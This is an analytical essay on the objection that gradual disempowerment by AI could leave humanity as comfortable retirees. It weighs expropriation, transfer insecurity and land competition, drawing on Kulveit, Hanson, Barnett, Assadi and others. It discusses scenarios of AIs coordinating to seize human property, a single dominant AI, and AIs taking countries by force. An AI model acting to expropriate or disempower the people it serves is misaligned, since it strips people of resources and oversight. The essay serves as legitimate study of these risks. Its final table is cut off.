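# The comfortable retirement objection to gradual disempowerment

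## What the objection says and what it answers

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the process could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity would be permanently disempowered and irreversibly lose its potential.

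The comfortable retirement objection, or retirement objection for short, accepts much of this story but denies that it is so bad. Retired people produce little and have little say over the economy around them, yet many live well on savings and pensions. If AI makes people much richer, humanity could live the same way, and its shrinking share of influence would matter little. The usual answer, the insecurity reply, is that people without influence cannot rely on their welfare, because others may withdraw it or it may lose its value, and they could do nothing about either.

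### The argument of the paper

Kulveit and colleagues first ask why institutions serve people at all. They use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and they apply it to whole societies as well as to computer programs. They think economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned today for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work, taxes and cooperation, so they have to keep people fed, schooled and reasonably willing. They call this dependence implicit alignment. They suspect that it does more to keep institutions aligned than deliberate steering does, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

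"Gradual Disempowerment" gives the example of a shopper in a rich country who can reliably buy a cup of coffee. The coffee is available because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay, and the shopper has money mainly from paid work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and payments for labour about 60%, so most transactions involve people as both buyers and paid workers. States also depend on people. A government funded by skilled workers' taxes has a reason to build schools, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey. The paper contrasts this with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Culture depends on people because ideas need human minds to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers usually declined along with them.

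AI weakens both supports. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI may come to do nearly all cognitive work, and firms that insist on close human oversight would then lose out to firms that hand control to AI. States would feel the same pressure from rival states. As wages shrink, people's spending has less influence on the economy, and a strike has no force when AI can replace the strikers. A government that taxes the profits of AI needs its citizens less. Losses in one area also carry over into the others, since companies can use economic power to shape policy and public opinion, which brings them more economic power. Society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if no AI plots against anyone and each system does roughly what its owner asked.

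### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The paper describes a milder and a more extreme outcome, and the retirement objection depends on distinguishing them. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people keep or gain wealth in absolute terms while their share of economic, cultural or political influence shrinks. Labour's share of output falls towards zero, but people may still profit from growth through capital they own, redistribution, or a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone). Meanwhile AI systems control more of the resources and make more of the decisions, until almost all economic activity might serve ends unrelated to people, even though the economy would appear to be booming by the usual measures.

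Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could be pleasant. In government, they can imagine less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. In culture, they compare it to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and networks are in some ways livelier than ever but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. They call cultural disempowerment "not obviously bad in and of itself", though they worry that people would be less able to check harmful trends. In the economy, they allow that quality of life may never fall below its present level, but they object that humanity would still have lost the ability to direct resources towards goals it chooses.

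Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer reliably meet their own needs or affect what happens to them. They might struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because the supply chains that only humans need deteriorate. Entertainment and pleasurable drugs might still be cheap. Laws might become unintelligible to the people living under them, and the state might treat citizens as a nuisance to manage. The authors compare people in this condition to cattle on an industrial farm. The comparison is a little odd here, since farm cattle do get food and shelter, but they have no say in how long that continues, which is close to the worry behind the insecurity reply.

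Nobody in this debate defends absolute disempowerment, but they disagree about whether relative disempowerment leads to it. Kulveit and colleagues think it probably would if it went far enough, because human flourishing takes substantial resources and people who cannot influence outcomes have no way to secure those resources. The objector thinks people could keep losing power relative to AI indefinitely without becoming poor.

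The gap between the two conditions can be wide. Suppose the economy grows 1,000-fold while the human share of income falls from 100% to 2%. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, had roughly this scale in mind in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, when he described a "small rump of legacy humans" who nominally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's. If total income was 100 units at the start, it is now 100,000, and people receive 2,000, which makes them 20 times richer than before. But they have only a fiftieth of the spending power, so AI systems and the organisations they run spend 49 units for every unit that people spend.

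The general rule is that human income changes by the growth factor multiplied by the remaining share:

*change in human income = growth of the economy × human share = 1,000 × 0.02 = 20*

People gain in absolute terms as long as their share stays above one divided by the growth factor, which is 0.1% for 1,000-fold growth. They gain throughout the transition if output doubles faster than their share halves. Growing 1,000-fold takes about ten doublings, while falling to 2% takes fewer than six halvings, so if both changes proceed at a steady pace, people become richer every year while becoming less important.

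The 20-fold gain is an average, so a few owners could receive nearly all of it. It also assumes that the things people need do not become more expensive relative to everything else.

Some critics would reject the 2%. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson points out that if AIs earn no wages, all income is capital income (dividends, interest, rent), and humans own the capital. On that view the human share need not fall much, though very few people may end up with it. This is separate from the retirement objection, whose proponents can accept the 2% and ask what is wrong with it.

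### From choosing a country to "Life after work"

The comparison with retirement is older than the paper. In a 2009 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson argued against the view that the most important thing about future robots is that they have the right values. He asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. He said people would look for friends, cheap goods, demand for their skills and a low risk of robbery. Hardly anyone would look for a nation of short, sickly and stupid people, or choose by how the inhabitants answered a survey about values. Someone choosing a country to retire in would care less about demand for their skills, but just as much about the rest.

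Hanson thought that living among robots vastly more capable than humans would be like choosing where to retire. People would have little work to sell, so they would mainly need neighbours who respect their property. He proposed shared law as the safeguard. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects human owners, people's retirement income should buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

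*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) develops the idea into a detailed scenario. "Ems" are emulations of particular human brains that run on fast computers and take over most jobs, in an economy that may double every few weeks. Humans live comfortably on the margins. In the chapter on humans, Hanson explains that they originally owned everything from which the new economy grew, and as a group they could hold on to real estate, stocks, bonds and patents. He calls it "a reasonable hope" that they become the retirees of that world. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he recommended making sure beforehand that everyone has assets or insurance to live on, because all humans would have to retire quickly.

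Matthew Barnett used the comparison against *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), replying within five hours of Kulveit posting the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 January 2025. Barnett argued that groups often lose relative power as economies grow without their members becoming worse off. Barnett's example was the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) had used for the opposite purpose. Barnett also argued that humans and AIs with quite different goals could trade and both gain, and that AIs may have moral claims of their own.

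An earlier post by Barnett, *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, calls this outcome "peaceful human disempowerment". Humanity loses much of its relative share of wealth, prestige and decision-making authority, but without violence or catastrophe, and individuals need not end up worse off. The definition excludes cases in which AIs steal all human wealth or subvert the legal system so completely that humans lose all their rights. This separates the moral question from the question of how likely disempowerment is to stay peaceful, which the definition leaves open.

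Another commenter on the forum, Ian Turner, asked what humans would have to trade once machines outdid them at almost everything. Barnett's reply is the plainest version of the retiree analogy. He said people would still own land, businesses and investments, and could exchange them for goods and services, much as retirees live on savings, investments and government welfare without working. Turner also asked what "peacefully and lawfully" could mean when one side is so much stronger. Barnett answered that every individual is already helpless against the rest of society combined, yet most people live without constant fear because the law protects them. He argued that laws could protect humans from far more powerful AIs in the same way.

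By October 2025 the analogy had become a numerical forecast. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive, but argue that most people would still be vastly better off because wages are only one source of income. They consider a tenfold rise in GDP a very conservative estimate of what full automation would bring. They calculate that if US tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could close the funding gap in Social Security (the public pension system), lower the retirement age to 18 and raise the average payment to over $150,000 per adult per year.

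The arithmetic is plausible. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so the payments would come to about $40 trillion a year. That is more than the country's current output of around $30 trillion, but only about 13% of an economy ten times as large. Federal revenue is now about 17% of GDP. At that rate, the payments would take nearly four-fifths of federal revenue, so the forecast depends on politics as well as growth.

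Barnett and colleagues also expect private wealth to help. They write that in a much richer world, even a small amount of capital would probably secure "a comfortable retirement". They count on welfare programmes, which have grown as countries became richer, to support people with no capital. Their example is Qatar, where migrants make up roughly 94% of the workforce and citizens, the other 6%, receive most of the welfare benefits. Those citizens get minimum pensions worth more than $5,700 a month and can retire as early as 50. After full automation, humanity would be in the position of the citizens, with trillions of digital workers in place of the migrants.

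The three authors have a commercial interest in this future. Their company, Mechanize, builds simulated work environments for training AI models and sells them to the leading AI developers. Its long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025) puts the potential market at around $60 trillion a year, the total pay of all the world's workers.

### The objection in five premises

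Hanson and Barnett present the objection mostly through comparisons. As an argument, it needs five premises:

1. Output rises enormously.
2. People keep a claim on that output, through property or through transfers (payments from the state, such as pensions or a basic income).
3. The claim lasts.
4. The claim keeps buying what people need.
5. Welfare is what matters, and influence matters only as a means to it.

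If all five premises hold, relative disempowerment takes away little or nothing that people should care about. In the numerical example, the 1,000-fold growth comes from premise 1 and the 2% share from premise 2. Premise 3 is that people still have a share of about that size generations later, and premise 4 is that an income 20 times larger still covers food, housing and whatever else they depend on.

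Few people dispute premise 1, since Kulveit and colleagues also expect substantial growth. Premise 2 has support even from some people who worry about AI. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, describes a world with cheap substitutes for human workers, in which capital earns all of the income and the humans who own it become very wealthy. But it lists strong protection of property among the conditions, so it assumes premise 3. Davidson adds that if AIs did earn good wages, humans could tax those wages at more than half. But Davidson expects only a small fraction of humans to own significant capital, so for most people premise 2 would depend on transfers.

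The insecurity reply targets premises 3 and 4. Its defenders doubt that the claim would last because the property could be expropriated, meaning taken without adequate compensation, either by force or by a change in the law. They also argue that transfers would make people dependent on the state's money just as the state stopped needing them. Turner made a related point in a follow-up comment on the forum, asking whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism that kept humans out of their habitat. The main worry about the claim's buying power is that people would have to compete with far richer AI systems for scarce things.

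Premise 3 also has a supporting argument, which develops Hanson's point about shared law. In an interview on episode 48 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Guive Assadi proposes giving AIs property rights. He argues that AIs would come to rely on the property system and find it extremely valuable, which would give them a reason not to undermine it by robbing or killing humans. Duvenaud doubts that the machine economy would respect human ownership, but even he grants that keeping humans alive would be very cheap and that the outcome is not certain.

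The insecurity reply does not dispute premise 5. Someone who cares only about welfare can still want influence to protect it. The reply therefore works on the objectors' own terms, but it would fail if law, the self-interest of AIs or the low cost of supporting people kept them well off without influence.

Another reply attacks premise 5 by arguing that people would lose something important even if their comfort were guaranteed. Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment an enormous loss of potential even if living standards never fall. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise includes a case in which humans stay "numerous and materially prosperous" but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. On that account, people are disempowered only if they have handed over decisions and also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Delegation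 alone does not count, because people routinely delegate while keeping the power to change the goals and take the authority back. A retiree who can never dismiss the fund manager, for example, has lost control of the money, even in years when the fund does well.

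## Whether people's income could be taken away

### What protects retirees today

The retirement objection holds only if people keep their claim on output. Retirees in rich countries have a fairly secure claim today, in part because they vote. Younger people also put up with paying for pensions, partly because they expect to draw one themselves, and many retirees have children who would be angry to see them destitute. The state depends on those younger people for taxes and staff, so it cannot easily ignore what they want for their parents or for their own old age.

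Full automation would remove most of this protection. No workers would be funding pensions from their wages and expecting to retire later, because all humans would already have retired. Retirees' children would still care about them but would be living on the same payments. The state would get its money and staff from AI. Elections and property law could continue. AI systems might also care about people, but Hanson wanted an argument that would work even if they did not.

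Elections and property law both depend on the state, and commenters on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disagreed about how much that matters. Jan Kulveit wrote that people in the US or UK often see property rights as very stable, but that these rights, like taxes on AI, last only while a state enforces them. Kulveit argued that if people live on dividends and transfers, the state becomes "a more load-bearing component of the system". Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now, since all property already depends on it completely. Davidson granted the point for people living on tax money, but expected many to own capital. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf said that a single theft does limited harm to someone who can still earn wages. A pensioner who loses their pension may starve because they can't go back to work.

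That answer explains why a failure of the state would hurt more, but it gives no reason to think failure is more likely. The likelihood depends on what someone would gain and lose by taking people's property.

### The expropriation calculation

Suppose that some group has the power to take everything people own. It could be a set of AI systems, a government or a few very rich humans. If the group cares only about its own gain, expropriation pays when

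*value of the property > cost of taking it + trade forgone + damage to trust in property*

People who took others' income might have to fight for it, and they would have to agree among themselves on a plan. They would also forgo trade in whatever the victims would have produced and sold if left alone. Taking the income would damage trust too, because other owners would see what happened, fear for their own property and invest less.

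Seizing property from a population of workers is difficult, badly damages trust, and sacrifices a lot of trade. Once human labour is worthless, the takers would lose almost no trade. People would still buy things, but with income from their property, which the takers would have after a seizure. People's security would then depend mostly on how difficult the property is to take and how much taking it would damage trust.

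It may also become easier to take people's income. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments today need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders and who come from the population they would have to suppress. Automated forces would remove that obstacle, and AI surveillance might let a state stop unrest before it began. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi replied that weak groups can often do serious harm to those who attack them, as insurgents do. The host, Daniel Filan, added that the more valuable the AIs' possessions, the more damage people could do by destroying them, though AIs might also be far better at security. Assadi did not put much weight on the point. A government also may not need to fight if it expropriates people by changing the law.

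The remaining protection is trust, since a seizure could frighten other owners and shrink the economy. People's small share of output gives them little power to resist, but it also limits what anyone could gain by taking it. In the earlier example, the economy produces 100,000 units and people receive 2,000, so the owners of the rest could raise their income from 98,000 to at most 100,000. If the seizure permanently shrank the economy by more than 2%, they would end up poorer than before, even if the seizure itself cost them nothing.

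### Why AIs might fear being next

Hanson gave an early version of this defence in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a follow-up to his 2009 post about choosing a country to retire in. He observed that everyone else could agree to kill today's retirees, to stop them being "useless parasites", and asked why nobody does. He answered that such an agreement is hard to reach, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. One agreement also makes the next easier, which gives everybody more reason to fear being the next victim. Groups with many ties to the rest of society are especially hard to attack, because they hear about the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it and suggest other victims instead.

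Hanson saw no more reason for robots to exterminate humans than for humans to exterminate retirees, as long as the robots stay well integrated into society, gain power gradually and peacefully, and respect the existing law at each step.

Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* builds on the same idea to defend giving AIs property rights. (Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company behind *Life after work*.) The main example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because taking everything Alaskans own would destroy confidence that anyone else's property was safe.

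To show how bad that can be, Assadi cites War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, under which the government nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned food from peasants. According to the figures Assadi gave AXRP, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest fell by 40%, and Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their population. The example is limited as a comparison because Russia was also fighting a civil war, and because the Bolsheviks were robbing the people who grew the food and ran the factories. A peasant who expects to lose the harvest plants less. Humans living on dividends would have no output to cut back, so robbing them would harm the economy only if it frightened the AIs that do the work.

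Filan doubted that taking humans' property would make AIs fear for their own. If Alaskans lost their property, Californians could easily imagine being next, because they are in much the same position. But AIs could limit the rule to entities that produce nothing, and any AI still doing useful work would be safe. Assadi answered that today's useful model will one day be obsolete while still owning its savings, and the rule would then apply to it too. Filan suggested that AIs might avoid this through upgrades, since engineers can inspect and alter them far more easily than they can human brains. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too, perhaps as digital emulations.

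Assadi's answer works if AI progress continues for a long time and AIs care about what they own after they stop being useful. It works less well if an old model can hand its wealth and goals to a newer one, because the old model then never has to live as a retiree. Assadi is also cautious about the comparison with human retirees, since people have special norms about the old that AIs may not share, but the argument does not need those norms. Assadi notes that hunter-gatherers generally have weak property rights and sometimes murder a skilled hunter who refuses to share. This suggests that large societies protect property because doing so is useful, not because of an instinct. But the powerful could then replace this convention if they found a more useful one.

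### Where the defence fails

Assadi names conditions under which AIs would have little reason to hold back from taking people's income. One is that a single AI surpasses everyone else. It would not need an economy with other owners, and there would be nobody left whose trust it could lose. Assadi puts the chance of a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI software at only 5–10%, mainly because the supply of chips would not grow in time and the AIs would have to generate all their own training data.

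People's property could also be at risk from a group of AIs that can coordinate far better than humans. Property rights let agents who do not fully trust each other cooperate, so agents who could cooperate without them might abandon them. Assadi thinks even very capable AIs would have secrets and find it hard to bind themselves to promises. For example, they might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it. Assadi also argues that a moderate gap in sophistication is harmless, since the property of someone selling ice cream on a beach is safe even though Amazon is far better organised.

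Larger gaps between societies have ended badly for the weaker one. Assadi's clearest case of total expropriation that made sense for the takers is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the Tasmanians off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and by the time Europeans arrived, around 1800, they had lost most of their technology and had no authorities the settlers could negotiate with. The settlers killed most of them in a short war and moved the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. Assadi concludes that people would be in most danger if a powerful and separate society of AIs met human society suddenly.

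The removal of the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s is a harder case for the argument. The Cherokees had treaties with the federal government and had adopted European-style farming. Assadi says that expelling them harmed American interests, because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and later wars cost more. That may be right, but the government expelled them anyway, partly out of racism and partly because it could not keep settlers off the land. People can therefore lose their property even when taking it harms the taker.

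The argument also overlooks partial expropriation. AI owners would have much less reason to fear that their own property would be taken next if a government raised property taxes on idle human owners a little each decade than if it took everything at once, because ordinary tax rises seldom cause investors to flee. People could lose most of their property this way without anybody breaking the law.

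### Why transfers are less secure than property

Many people own little and would depend on transfers from the state. Transfers are easier to take away than property, since the state already has the money and only has to stop paying. A cut in pensions also gives property owners no reason to fear that their own property will be taken.

Barnett and colleagues still expect states to be generous. Social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% in the twenty-first. They add that the rich have failed to stop this, and that if wealthy people could reliably get their way, they would have abolished progressive income tax long ago.

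But states needed their citizens throughout that period. If that need is why they extended schooling and political rights, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, a century of rising welfare is poor evidence of how states would treat citizens they didn't need. Barnett and colleagues have a partial answer, because much of the money goes to people who work little, such as the elderly and disabled. But those groups have votes and working relatives, and most workers expect to be old one day. The trend shows that states will support a dependent minority when a productive majority wants them to, and after full automation there would be no productive human majority.

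Oil states are the closest thing to a test of whether people's income could be taken away, because their governments can fund themselves with revenue that takes few workers to produce. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) treat these states as a warning about governments funded by taxes from AI, and therefore want a tax on the use of AI models passed early, while governments still have a reason to pass it.

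Qatar, the example Barnett and colleagues use, relies on oil revenue and pays its citizens generous pensions, so such revenue does not always make governments stingy. But it does tend to make them less accountable, and citizens may have little recourse if the ruler cuts their pensions. Qatar's citizens also have an advantage over the migrants who do most of the work, because the state can send migrants home. It could not easily remove AI systems that ran its ministries and police.

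Davidson suggested a way to reduce people's dependence on transfers. The state could tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the yearly return. People would then have an income without needing a new political decision every year. It would have the stronger protection that property has, though a later government could repeal the law or tax the returns.

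A commenter worried that rulers who could easily afford to keep humanity alive might still prefer to spend the money on something else, or force everyone to upload into computers to cut costs. Davidson replied that keeping today's population alive would be very cheap, even if each person had up to eight children, though the limit on children would have to tighten later. A low cost would make support easier to afford, but someone would still have to be willing to pay for it.

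### Why a promise to pay may not be credible

Economists have studied this problem in a setting without AI. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) asked why nineteenth-century elites gave poor people the vote when they could have kept power and paid them off. They argued that the poor had no reason to believe the payments would continue.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. In some periods the poor are able to revolt, but in others a revolt would gain them nothing. The elite can respond to the threat of revolt by sharing income while keeping power, or by extending the vote, which permanently lets the poor majority set taxes. The elite shares income only while it is threatened, and the poor know in advance that the payments will stop when the danger passes.

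A small example shows how much the promise is worth. Suppose that redistribution gives a poor person 1 unit a year, and that people value each year 5% less than the year before. The vote, which secures the payment every year, is worth 20 units. Let *q* be the chance that the poor can threaten revolt in any given year. A promise made during a threat brings 1 unit now, but later payments arrive only in years when the threat returns:

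*value of the promise = 1 + 19q*

If the poor can always revolt, the promise is worth 20, as much as the vote. If they can revolt one year in ten, it is worth 2.9. If they can never revolt again, it is worth only the payment they get today. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude from this that a well-organised working class may be less likely to win the vote, because it can keep enforcing the payments without voting. They think this may help explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, set up a welfare state.

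Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected their proposition about when an elite extends the vote and when it merely pays, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a comment on that correction. The arithmetic above assumes only that the elite pays under threat and at no other time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) described the same problem in its background paper for the economics prize Acemoglu and Robinson shared: an elite's promise of reform is often not credible because the elite will later have an incentive to break it.

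Automated police and armies could push *q* towards zero. A promise of universal basic income would then be worth little unless recipients already held power that nobody could take away. In the model they do, because the elite cannot take back the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this assumption by saying that it is hard to exclude people once they have voting rights and parties. Excluding them would be much easier if they could no longer strike or revolt, so the security of people's income in democracies would depend on how long their votes still had an effect.

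### Whether the vote would still protect people

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, are fairly confident that people would keep their income. They propose "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own and AIs would run. To the objection that these companies could end up controlling much of the economy, they reply that governments could tax them and redistribute the money, perhaps with less economic harm than taxing people does, since AIs may not value leisure. They add that humans would keep the power to vote and regulate, so they could ban AI from critical sectors or allow a company to grow only if it had a good record.

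Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but with less effect. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, and voters might be unable to follow the answers. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit compared this to the British monarchy, since human owners and voters might also keep their formal position while somebody else makes the decisions. Officials have collected customs duties in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in the rates and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no say in either.

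A commenter objected that kings did not lose power so quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI was executed in France. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew they might be deposed or killed if they refused. On this reading, the equivalent would be AIs seizing some countries by force and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment. The commenter allowed that persuasion also played a part, since some aristocrats who read Voltaire came to agree with him. Another commenter thought that medieval kings had never been as powerful as they claimed. They depended on nobles, who found a king useful for settling disputes, and that reason for having one weakened when kings began to gain real power.

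The objection seems right about the history, and it weakens the monarchy as an example of power slipping away unnoticed. But what happened to the kings afterwards matters more for whether people's income is secure. The British royal family gave way and still lives in palaces, which is a strong example of comfortable retirement, but Louis XVI was executed. Even the British family keeps its public funding because Parliament continues to approve it, and supporting one family is a small expense.

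### How small the risk would have to be

Nobody can put a reliable number on the chance that people would lose their income, but a simple calculation shows what different numbers would mean. If the chance of a permanent withdrawal is *p* each year, the chance that the income survives *t* years is (1 − *p*)*ᵗ*. With a 1% yearly risk:

| Period | Chance that the income survives |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 78% |
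| 100 years | 37% |
| 500 years | 0.7% |

A retiree might accept this risk, because a pension has to last only a few decades. Humanity would need its income for as long as it hoped to exist. For humanity to have a 90% chance of keeping that income for 500 years, the yearly risk of losing it would have to be about 0.02%, or 1 in 4,700.

The risk might fall over time, because institutions may become sturdier with age and AIs may grow more dependent on property law as they accumulate wealth. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every century, the income would have about a 13% chance of lasting forever. The calculation also treats every loss of income as permanent. Pensioners who can vote, or who have working children, can often get a cut reversed, so a 1% yearly risk would be much less serious for them. People who had lost all influence would get their income back only if whoever took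 it decided to return it.

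## Whether people's wealth could lose its buying power

Suppose nobody breaks the law or cancels a pension, and people keep their claim on output for as long as they like. The retirement objection still depends on premise 4, that the claim keeps buying what people need. An income 20 times larger buys 20 times as much only if prices stay the same.

### Why relative share matters for land

Competition from rich AI systems could reduce people's buying power for goods whose supply is hard to increase, such as land, minerals and the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nobody can produce much more land, so extra spending on it mostly raises its price, and the land goes to whoever pays most. For most other goods, such as chairs or legal advice, producers can meet extra demand from AI systems, and automation makes each unit cheaper.

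In the earlier example, the economy grows 1,000-fold and people end up with 2% of its income, which makes them 20 times richer. If buyers as a whole keep spending the same fraction of their income on land, rents rise 1,000-fold as well. People can then rent only a fiftieth of the land they had:

*land compared with before = rise in income ÷ rise in rents = 20 ÷ 1,000 = 1/50*

That fraction is the same as people's share of income. Faster growth would not help, because rents would rise as fast as people's income. Farming now uses about 0.6 hectares per person worldwide, and a fiftieth of that is about 120 square metres, less than half a tennis court. Nobody could live off such a plot with present methods. People could spend more of their income on land, but even going from 10% of it to all of it would leave them with only a fifth as much land as before.

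How bad this gets depends on AI systems' demand for land. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5% of world income today. They presume that this share would rise to 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world, but think it may stay low for a long time before that. The people in the example could afford as much land as before only if rents rose no more than 20-fold, which would require resources' share of income to fall from 5% to 0.1%. That might happen if growth came mostly from better chips and software, or if industry moved into space.

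### What landowners could keep

Rising land prices are less of a threat to people who already own land, because they don't have to rent and the rise makes them richer.

The answer also casts some doubt on the example. If people still owned all the land, and land still earned 5% of a total income of 100,000 units, they would receive 5,000 units in rent alone. But the example gives them only 2,000 units from all sources. Unless land's share of income has fallen, people must already have given up at least three-fifths of their land. They might have sold it willingly, since AI buyers could offer prices that few families would refuse, but the sellers' grandchildren would then have to rent.

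Property taxes could also force owners off their land. Suppose a household has an income of $50,000 and a plot worth $200,000, on which it pays a 1% property tax of $2,000 a year. If its income rose to $1 million after the transition but the plot's value rose to $200 million, the tax would be $2 million. The household would have to sell the plot or rent out part of it. Selling would leave it very rich, but similar land elsewhere would cost just as much. A government could prevent this by exempting homes or by limiting how fast the taxable value rises, as California does.

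Most homeowners also own less land than the price of their house suggests. Trammell and Patel point out that the value of a house usually comes from the building or from being near other people. For the price of the median US house, a buyer could get more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Buying land as protection against rising land prices is therefore quite cheap today, but few people have done it, and those who own no land are unprotected.

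### Luxury first, competition later

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview mentioned earlier, David Duvenaud said that automation would probably look very good for the average person at first. Almost every good and service would become much cheaper, and people might live in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grew around them. After that economy had doubled enough times, some basic resource, perhaps land or power, would become scarce again, and people would have to compete with machines for it.

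Duvenaud imagined a group of 10 to 100 people living contentedly on an acre of land. The same space, energy and sunlight could run millions of virtual beings, whom others might find more sympathetic or deserving. The government or others in the economy might come to see the humans' way of life as "criminally decadent". The group could then lose public support for its claim to the acre, in addition to being outbid for more land.

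Wiblin, the host, objected that people would surely have made a deal by then to keep part of the Earth. He argued that half the Earth's surface would be very valuable but is a negligible part of the solar system's resources, so AIs would have little reason to push people off it. Duvenaud asked who would make the deal. He compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A unified government that valued the monkeys could protect the jungle, but without one, each settler at the edge would have a reason to take the next bit of land, even with plenty of empty land elsewhere.

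Wiblin replied that AI might make agreements much easier to enforce, for example through a jointly built system that every party could inspect. Duvenaud agreed that coordination would probably improve, but worried that people would lose their influence first. Wiblin's point about space seems strong over the very long run, but it is weaker while machines can already use every square kilometre of the Earth and leaving is still expensive.

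### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Duvenaud and Beren Millidge both compare people after automation to aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution. Before industrialization, a small landowning class held most of the capital and ran the government. Factories, railways and canals needed huge investments, so the aristocrats seemed well placed to own the new economy too. Within 100 to 200 years they had little or no influence, and in many countries they lost it without violence.

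Millidge's first explanation is that the form of capital changed. Land had been a safe investment with a predictable yield, while factories were risky but could earn far more and grow much faster. Industrialists who started with little overtook landowners who stuck to land. People who own houses and shares in today's companies might similarly miss out on computing power, AI systems or kinds of capital that don't exist yet.

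Millidge thinks it is harder than it sounds to protect wealth by owning a small piece of everything, as index funds try to do. Index funds mostly hold large, established companies, but in an economic upheaval most of the growth comes from new ones. No fund holds every start-up, and a firm that grows quickly from its own profits may never need outside investors. Founders with rare skills can also bargain for a large stake when many investors are competing to fund them.

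Millidge then argues that some value would pass to the AIs even if people began with all the capital. To prevent this, owners would have to charge each AI exactly what the use of their capital was worth to it. Feudal landlords came close to charging tenants the full value of their land, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. But a landlord could not tell how much a factory would earn on the same site, so the industrialist kept part of the gain. AI agents could build up savings in the same way and reinvest them.

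Small losses in the original owners' share of wealth add up if they recur. If newcomers capture 1% of the value in each round of growth, that share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge believes that incumbents keep less than half of the value in each round. Even if they kept half, the original owners would have under 1% left after seven rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter, so the share would shrink sooner.

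During the Industrial Revolution, however, the value passed to other people. It can pass to AIs only if they can own property, or if they control it so completely that the human owner's title means little. Millidge thinks the second is likely, because shareholders already have little control over managers who know the business better. Wiblin and Duvenaud doubted that a society could deny property to its most productive members forever. Neither argument shows that AIs would own much soon, and a law against AI ownership would slow the transfer.

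Commenters on Millidge's essay disagreed about its example of European nobles. One wrote that the nobles' heirs are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. Others replied that this counts only the families who survived, and mentioned the French royals and China's Qing dynasty. One commenter cited an estimate that nobles made up 3–4 million of Europe's 170–190 million people in the eighteenth century, or about 2%, and doubted that even 0.1% of the population now lives off land as they did. Another replied that 7% of US tax returns include rental income, and guessed that more than 1% of Americans could live on land rents alone.

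None of these figures tracks the same families over time, as a proper test would. Duvenaud understood that the English aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Millidge thought their descendants were probably no worse off than they would have been without industry, and that a minor rich person today lives better than a powerful lord did. If Millidge is right, the aristocracy lost most of its share and still had a comfortable retirement. Millidge expects that after automation people will similarly have a higher quality of life for a long time while their share of the economy shrinks.

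### How share and wealth come apart

Modest differences in returns would be enough to produce this result. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and AIs own 10%, and people's wealth grows by 8% a year while the AIs' grows by 10%, with all prices measured in ordinary manufactured goods.

| Years | Growth of human wealth | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
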